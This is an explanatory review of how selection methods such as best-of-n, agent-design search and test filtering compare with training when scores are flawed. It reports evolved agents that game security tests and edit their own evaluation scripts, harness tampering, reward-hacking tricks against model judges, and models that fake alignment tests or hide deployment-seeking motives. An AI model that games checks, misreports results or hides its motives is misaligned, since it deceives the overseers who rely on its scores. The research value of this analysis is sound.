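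### Gains and losses in sixteen evolved agents

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a broader test. The team ran four improvement methods, including GEPA, on two agent designs and two benchmarks, which produced sixteen evolved agents. One benchmark has 97 customer-service tasks in banking, and the other has 89 tasks in a computer terminal. All the agents used GPT-5.4. They ran each starting agent and each evolved agent eight times on every task.

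The average success rate rose in eleven of the sixteen cases, by as much as 6.6 points. Each of the sixteen agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some tasks that the starting agent had solved. In one case, the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10 while its success rate rose by 5.2 points, so a loop that uses only the average would not detect the losses.

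Some of this turnover is probably chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same unchanged agent made two sets of eight attempts, there would be a 49% chance that only one set included a success. The change in average success rate is a steadier measure, though it doesn't show which abilities a user would lose.

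The results on new tasks in *Beneath the Surface* are less encouraging than those for AIDE². Averaging the paper's figures over all sixteen agents gives a gain of about 2.8 points on the tasks that supplied feedback, a gain of 1.6 points on tasks from the same benchmark that the loop never used, and a loss of 0.1 points on a different benchmark of the same general type. On the different benchmark, average success rose for only seven of the sixteen. Some of what these loops found therefore helped on other tasks from the same benchmark, but little of it helped on a different one. Eight of the eleven agents with a higher success rate also cost more to run.

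The team also tested whether the highest-scoring agent is the best one to build on. For each benchmark and agent design, they took the four evolved agents and used the same process to propose three further changes to each. In none of the four groups did the highest-scoring agent improve the most on average. A greedy loop may therefore keep building on a design that has little room to improve.

Stricter acceptance had a drawback here too. The team replayed the decisions in all sixteen loops with a rule that required a higher average and limited the losses on individual tasks. The original rules had kept the best available candidate in 15 of the 16 replays, and the stricter rule kept it in 6. This is partly because the original rules kept more candidates, which gave them more chances to include the best one.

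### Loops that found flaws in the score

Secure programming gives a clear example of a selection loop that went wrong. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The code has to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. The starting agent's code did both on 46.7% of the 30 tasks used for the search.

In one variant of the loop, the proposer could read the scoring program's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any version whose functional pass rate did not fall. The winning agent scored 100% on both function and security, but when the researchers read the code it had written, they found that the code passed the attack tests without being secure.

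That result occurred even though the agents worked in isolation and the system restored the scoring files after every change. When the researchers removed these protections, the agent edited the evaluation script, and the loop reported 100% on every measure. Protecting the scoring program is evidently necessary, but it doesn't help if the tests are too weak.

Another failure did not require access to the scoring program. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps the results. Several of the resulting agents had details of the search tasks built into their design. One treated every fault as a program reading past the end of its memory while decoding text, and based every repair on that diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct often enough on the search tasks for the agent to survive selection.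 The system raised the security score by 20 points on those tasks but did not raise it on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash.

When the score counted only functional tests and left out security, the loops raised security slightly on the search tasks but lowered it on the least familiar ones, by 3.4 points on the C and C++ projects and 7.1 points on a benchmark of web applications. Each set had about 30 tasks, so these drops amount to one or two tasks and are weak evidence of harm. They do show that improving function did not generally improve security.

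The paper's own method, Harmony Harness, keeps several incumbent designs that balance function and security differently, and stores general tools separately from those specific to one benchmark. It raised security by 36.6 points on the C and C++ search tasks and by 20 points on unfamiliar kinds of crash. Adding security to the selection process helped, although nearly half of the gain did not carry over to the unfamiliar crashes.

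### Changes that tamper with the loop

An agent that can rewrite its own code may also change how the loop runs, scores or records it. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) call such a change harness tampering when it breaks a condition the result depends on. Overwriting a recorded accuracy with 100% is an obvious example. Their definition also covers leaving out required tests, using data without permission and crediting a result to the wrong version. It does not require intent to cheat.

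Researchers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit the published runs of four self-improving systems. It flagged at least one problem in 84.6% of rounds for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 18.3% for AFlow. It also flagged 29.6% of rounds for a fifth system, ScientistOne, which can alter its workspace but does not rewrite its own harness.

These rates may be much too high. The researchers had first tested the auditor on changes they planted, and it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, the auditor will wrongly flag a round of ten harmless edits 48% of the time. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The researchers also inspected a sample of the findings by hand, but the reported rates come from the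 model.

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, flagged problems introduced in the first ten rounds often stayed in the line of descent until the end of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 flagged problems in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Selection by score favors removing a problem only if the problem lowers the score.

A system with a high rate of such findings can still make real progress. HyperAgents was also one of the four methods in *Beneath the Surface*, where its agents had a higher average success rate in all four cases when the researchers measured them separately. Those runs were different from the audited ones, but they suggest that a loop can improve an agent and damage its own record-keeping at the same time.

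### When repeated selection finds general improvements

As real improvements become rare, more of the versions that beat the incumbent do so through lucky scores or exploits. When Hu and Tang ran their loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first round delivered 90% to 112% of the final gain. They restarted the loop from a good instruction with 16 selection tasks. On TREC, only about 5% of rewrites then helped, and the loop's reported gain was 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points. AIDE² was still finding useful changes after 80 proposals, perhaps because an agent's code leaves more room for improvement than a short instruction.

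Varied tasks make narrow tricks less effective. An agent that assumes every fault is the same memory error can win on 30 similar repairs, but that assumption would do little to raise a grade averaged over model training, contest algorithms and prompt design. Hidden scores help similarly, because an agent that cannot see the final test must use general methods to do well on it. Neither measure helps against a fault that doesn't affect the score on any task, such as insecure code in a loop that tests only whether programs work.

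How much each of these conditions contributes is not yet known, because AIDE² and the secure-programming loops differed in their tasks, models, acceptance rules and what the proposer could see. A direct test would run the same loop with the same proposer and budget, changing only whether the agent sees the selection score, and compare the final agents on an outside benchmark. Developers can already test the final agents from their own loops on an outside benchmark, as long as the result does not influence which version they keep.

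## Whether selection applies the same pressure as training

Selection and training both make high-scoring behaviour more common, and when the score is flawed, both can favour behaviour that only looks good. OpenAI's experiments compared how much quality each method lost at a given proxy score, and selection was not clearly safer. The two may differ in which behaviours they can reach, how precisely the score guides the search, whether the effect lasts, whether it spreads to other tasks, and whether it can shape a model's motives.

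### Which behaviours each can reach

Wahi considers the systems each method could produce within a budget, such as a number of candidates or an amount of computing, and compares methods by the most that the proxy could overrate any of those systems on average. If training can produce every system that best-of-n can, then by definition its worst case must be at least as bad as that of best-of-n. A real training run may not find that worst case.

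Distance from the original model only loosely limits how much overrating can increase. If the error in the score always lies within a range of width M, a shift of d nats can add at most M·√(d/2) to the average overrating. Selecting the best of 16 causes a shift of up to 1.84 nats, for which the limit is 96% of M.

Methods cannot be ranked by the size of the shift they cause either. In Wahi's earlier example with three outputs, a small shift towards the overrated output increased the average error, while a much larger shift away from it reduced the error.

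Wahi's larger example has five outputs, including two rare, poor ones that the proxy overrates. Wahi uses it to compare best-of-n with an idealized form of training that multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ·score) and rescales the results. As either method is applied more strongly, true quality rises from 0.31 to a peak just below 0.7, then falls. In the example's published values, the two methods also give nearly the same true quality at equal proxy scores. At a proxy score of 0.78, true quality is 0.68 for the best of 8 and 0.67 for idealized training. At 0.92, which best-of-n reaches with about 50 candidates, it is 0.40 for both. The formula describes the ideal result of training but not the process by which a network reaches it, and the two methods differ most in that process.

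Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared selection and training on a real model. They took 32 regulations whose loopholes governments or other institutions had later closed, removed the fixes, and had the model Qwen3-30B-A3B propose strategies that would score well under the old rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, while sampling the same number of strategies from the unchanged model found 54%. These figures count every known loophole found during the search, so they measure how many each method reached, not the quality of one top-scoring answer.

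The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training, because the training runs also received a growing list of patches against exploits already found, which pushed the search towards new ones. The list alone doesn't explain the advantage, since prompting the unchanged model with such a list found only 43% of the loopholes. The gap in score was sometimes much larger than the gap in loopholes found. In an environment about social-media engagement, training reached a score 25 times as high as repeated prompting.

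Training also has trouble reinforcing behaviour that the model almost never shows. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a second model as judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as the words "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known tricks of this sort, and the model did not learn any of them in control runs of 300 training steps.

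The team therefore added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning data at different rates. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and predicted that training would first exploit the trick with the highest product. The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which a trick took hold. Every trick that took hold had initially earned at least 1.92 rewards per step of 256 responses, or 0.75% of responses, which is common enough to appear in about 11% of best-of-16 pools. At this small scale, training exploited only tricks that modest selection could also have found. Longer runs can probably reach rarer behaviour.

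### How finely the score steers the search

Best-of-n uses the scores on each task only to pick a winner, while training can use every score to adjust the model. In GRPO, the group-based method that Lyu and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's reward, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely.

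With eight answers per group and a judge that only accepts or rejects, an accepted answer gets the weight

√(7(1−q)/(8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepted. If it accepted one answer in eight, that answer's weight is 2.47. If it accepted six, each gets 0.54. A trick that succeeds where every honest attempt fails therefore receives an especially strong push. In the experiment, tricks took hold only on hard questions. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, a trick took hold on the hard questions alone in seven pairs, and never on the easy questions.

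Scoring each group of outputs is a small selection, much like best-of-8. But training uses the result to update the model before it writes the next group, and repeats this thousands of times. Each update moves the weights in a direction that raises the score. If a small change would let a bad model pass a test, training has a good chance of finding that change, while selection can find it only if a candidate happens to pass.

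### Filtering finished models by an alignment test

This difference matters most for tests that a misaligned model can learn to pass. Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model would produce an aligned one, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. The developer picks ideas at random, trains a model from each, and keeps the first that passes. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so the chosen model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer trains about 5.6 models on average.

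The developer could instead make passing the test part of the training objective. If a slight change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass, training may make that change. Every model would then pass, and the chance that a model is aligned would still be 10%. On this argument, filtering and training differ in kind, because resampling never turns a misaligned model that fails into one that passes.

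The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Ideas from one research community probably share many assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of them work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but the first model to pass now has only a 35% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail before one passes, the chance drops to 19%, because ten failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

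It also assumes that the developer accepts the first model that passes instead of looking for the highest score. Suppose misaligned models that fool the test get 100%, while aligned models that pass get 95% because they admit some faults. The first model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned. The top scorer among 20 models has at most a 15% chance, because at least one of the 20 will usually have fooled the test.

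Developers also rarely just discard a failed model. Suppose the developer modifies each failed model once, and half of them then pass with their motives unchanged. Then 95% of aligned models and 55% of misaligned ones eventually pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to 16%. The more precisely a developer uses test results to decide what to change, the more the process resembles training on the test.

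The result also depends on the share of ideas that work. If only 1% do, passing the test raises the chance of alignment to 8%. A second test with independent errors would raise the chance in the original example from 50% to 90%, but two tests of similar behaviour probably miss some of the same models. It would also take about 11 models to get one success, and few developers could afford to discard ten full-size models.

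There is also a case for training on the test. The odds of alignment after a pass are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

This holds however the developer trained the model. In the original example, filtering gives 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Training on the test may reduce the factor of 9 to 1, which makes the test useless as a filter, but it could also raise the share of models that are aligned. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by filtering, which gives 50%.

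Such a large improvement is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake its answers and its values may still be easy to change. Late in training, a capable model might learn only to fake its answers. A developer could also use failed tests to learn which ideas are bad and drop them, which should work better than sampling from the same list again. If a test is known to be easy to fool, keeping it out of training still seems the better default, since it leaves the developer some way to notice a failure.

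### Whether the effect lasts and spreads

A best-of-n system returns to its original behaviour when somebody removes the selection step. Training changes the model's weights, which are hard to inspect, while revising a prompt leaves text that people can read and change back. Wahi points out that a selection system can also retain information if developers tune its judge or settings on past results, so the system as a whole may adapt even when the model doesn't.

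Training can make an exploit more frequent by rewarding it, whereas with plain best-of-n an exploit is no more likely on the thousandth task than on the first. In Lyu and colleagues' main training runs, a trick earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, and the rewards came faster as the model learned to produce the trick more often. In three of the six runs that began with only two tricks, training continued to improve the score after the first trick took hold, by later replacing it with one that the judge accepted more often.

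Training can also change behaviour on tasks that played no part in it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models trained to exploit coding tests then misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. Best-of-n on coding tasks can't do this, because it leaves the model unchanged. Choosing a checkpoint or an agent design can have wider effects, because it adopts all of the candidate's behaviour, including behaviour that wasn't scored. However, it can only yield an agent that both cheats on tests and misbehaves elsewhere if one of the candidates already does both.

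### When the winners become training data

The distinction between selection and training largely disappears when developers train on the outputs they select. In *rejection sampling*, a developer generates several answers to each prompt, keeps those that pass a check or score highest, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) lists Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models trained with repeated rejection sampling or best-of-n selection.

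Fine-tuning on selected outputs is mathematically close to reinforcement learning. A basic reinforcement learning update adds up, over all sampled outputs, the reward times the change in weights that would make the output more likely. If the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest, the rejected outputs add nothing to the sum, and the update is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training without negative examples as fine-tuning weighted by reward, and places the methods STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in this family. Most reinforcement learning, however, also lowers the probability of poor outputs and draws new samples after every update.

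Repeating selection and fine-tuning multiplies the effect of selection. The best of n candidates falls at or below score quantile u with probability u^n. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model reproduce this distribution exactly. For the best of n candidates from the new model, the probability is then (u^n)^n = u^(n²), the same as for the best of n² from the original. After r rounds, the result matches the best of n^r from the original model.

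Ten rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to a single choice among about 1.05 million candidates, although the developer generates only 40 answers per prompt. The final model's divergence from the original is up to 12.9 nats. If one output in a million contained an exploit that always scored highest, the final model would produce it 65% of the time, compared with 0.004% for the best of 40 answers from the original model.

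Real fine-tuning copies less exactly, and the model can only learn an exploit that appears in the samples. With 10,000 prompts, the first round generates 40,000 answers, and the chance that any of them contains a one-in-a-million exploit is only about 4%. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand answers would almost certainly appear.

Africa and Mani tested how fine-tuning a model on its own selected outputs affects its existing faults. They first gave seven open models faults such as reward hacking or sycophancy. Fine-tuning on one unselected answer per prompt lowered sycophancy by 0.7 percentage points, while fine-tuning on whichever of three answers the model was most confident in raised it by 4.2 points.

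They conclude that selection specifically causes the increase, but their results are mixed. The largest rise among these methods, 7.8 points, came from having the model rewrite its answer, which involves no choice among candidates. Choosing with a separate ranking model had no clear effect on sycophancy, though choosing with an outside reward model did increase it. Reward hacking usually fell, even without selection. Much of the change therefore came from fine-tuning on the model's own outputs.

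The effects also spread somewhat to other behaviour. The average score on a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from selection. The models' faults were also artificial. Ordinary instruction training seems to offer some protection, since sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base version of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version.

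### Whether selection can shape motives

A model's motives matter most in situations unlike those in which developers tested it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses a *behavioural selection model* to predict which motives a model might end up with, by considering which patterns of thought lead to actions that help those same patterns survive into the deployed system. Both training updates and a developer's decision to keep or discard a model affect which patterns survive.

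Several different motives do well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants high reward, or wants to be deployed, for its own sake. A *schemer* has a different long-term goal, such as power, and behaves well to get deployed. A model could also have a collection of narrow habits, such as flattering users and writing expected test answers into its code. All of these can produce nearly the same behaviour in training, so a score based on that behaviour can't distinguish them.

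Redwood Research is especially worried about developers who keep changing their methods until the warning signs disappear. For example, a developer might place a model in an isolated environment and honestly offer it control over its own reward. A model that wants reward above all would probably accept, which would reveal the problem. A model that wants to be deployed would refuse, because accepting might get it withdrawn. If the developer keeps adjusting training until no model accepts, the result could be an aligned model or one that hides its motives better, even if the test is never part of the training objective.

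This does not contradict the calculation in favour of filtering, which assumes that developers discard failures and draw again. Redwood Research expects competition to make developers modify what they have instead. Under that pressure, the assumption about learning from failures is the least likely to hold. But the argument is largely theoretical, and Redwood Research reports no experiment in which a developer's choices produced a model that had the goal of being deployed. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that misalignment increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent.

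A more basic objection is that "selecting hard enough" for something is too vague to predict a model's motives. A coding agent chosen for passing tests might be motivated to write correct code, to pass tests or to keep being used by the developer. If all three motives lead to the same test results, selection favours them equally. Selection also can't favour a motive that no candidate has, however well that motive would score. Similarly, trained models don't reliably maximize their reward, even in training, if they never try the actions that would earn it. Lyu and colleagues' control runs are a small example, since the judge would have rewarded tricks that the model almost never tried.

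To predict motives, one therefore has to know how training produces them and how much they vary among the candidates. Choosing among 12 training runs applies at most 2.5 nats of selection, which is far too little to create a complicated motive from nothing, though it could pick out such a motive if training had produced it in one of the runs. Models do often extend what they have learned to similar situations, so it is reasonable to expect a model selected for approval to seek approval where nobody tested it. Predictions about unfamiliar situations are much less reliable.

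An AI's motives may also change after selection ends. Redwood Research suggests that a deployed AI could revise its goals by reflecting on them, and that copies could pass new goals to each other through shared memory. The behavioural selection model does not cover these processes, though either could matter more than the original selection.

### Selection across generations of models

Developers often build new AI models from the methods, data or weights of successful old ones, so selection can also act over generations. Brennan and colleagues study a model in which every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only copies that take the rewarded action produce further copies.

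Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. An agent that always chooses the task is the most likely to succeed in any one generation, but its whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, so the line has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 generations. In the line that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If the environment rewards only the task, the line that always chooses the task grows fastest. The behaviour that repeated selection favours therefore depends on the range of situations the agents face. This result requires all copies to face the same conditions and failure to eliminate a copy completely, which is harsher than most development.

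Severe penalties can have the wrong effect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) compares four kinds of AI systems: those that genuinely comply with human wishes, those that only appear to, those that escape control, and those that openly follow their own aims.

In one worked case in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, merely appearing to comply reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Genuine compliance is the most successful strategy only if the penalty for misconduct is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Open misconduct does better when the penalty is smaller, and merely appearing to comply does better when it is larger, because evaluators sometimes penalize genuine compliance by mistake but never penalize the imitation.

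Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selection by alignment tests. Each simulated model is a list of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher ran five versions of the simulation, starting with exact copying and a fixed test, then adding distinct clusters of beliefs, random mutations and tests that change over time.

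A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well on the test but has negative true value. When test scores and true value were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% at the start to 35% at the end, compared with none when the two matched perfectly. Without mutation, stronger selection made little difference, because it could only act on beliefs already in the population. With mutation, strong selection raised test scores much higher, while average true value fell slightly.

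One result is less alarming than it looks because beliefs outside the "deceptive" cluster can also meet the definition of deceptive. That cluster supplied 10% of the available beliefs, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. But if the other two clusters were equally large, and each cluster had a standard deviation of 1 in both numbers with no correlation, about 26% of beliefs would have been deceptive before any selection.

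Improving the test's accuracy over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining this with mutation and with questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced it by 8.7 points and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test these measures in pairs, so it is unclear which combination matters. The simulated models have no goals and no awareness of being tested, so the simulation shows how a flawed test can spread bad traits through a population, but not whether selection would make a model want to deceive.

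### From filtering to training

The table lists practices from pure filtering at the top to training at the bottom, ordered mainly by how much each result influences the next candidates.

| Practice | What the score decides | What lasts | Where the next candidates come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Which answer the user receives | Nothing in the model | The same unchanged model |
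| Keeping the first independently trained model that passes a test | Which model to keep | The chosen weights | New training runs that ignore earlier results |
| Choosing the best checkpoint | Which saved weights to keep | The chosen weights | A training run that may already use a similar score |
| Changing the training method after failed tests | Which methods to keep | The methods and the resulting weights | Methods that developers revise using the results |
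| Revising an agent design over many rounds | Which design to build on | Code, prompts and tools | Revisions of the latest winner |
| Fine-tuning once on selected outputs | Which outputs the model learns to imitate | Changed weights | The fine-tuned model |
| Repeated selection and fine-tuning | Which outputs to imitate in each round | Weights that change every round | The model from the previous round |
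| Group-based reinforcement learning | How strongly to encourage or discourage each output | Weights that change at every step | The model after each small update |
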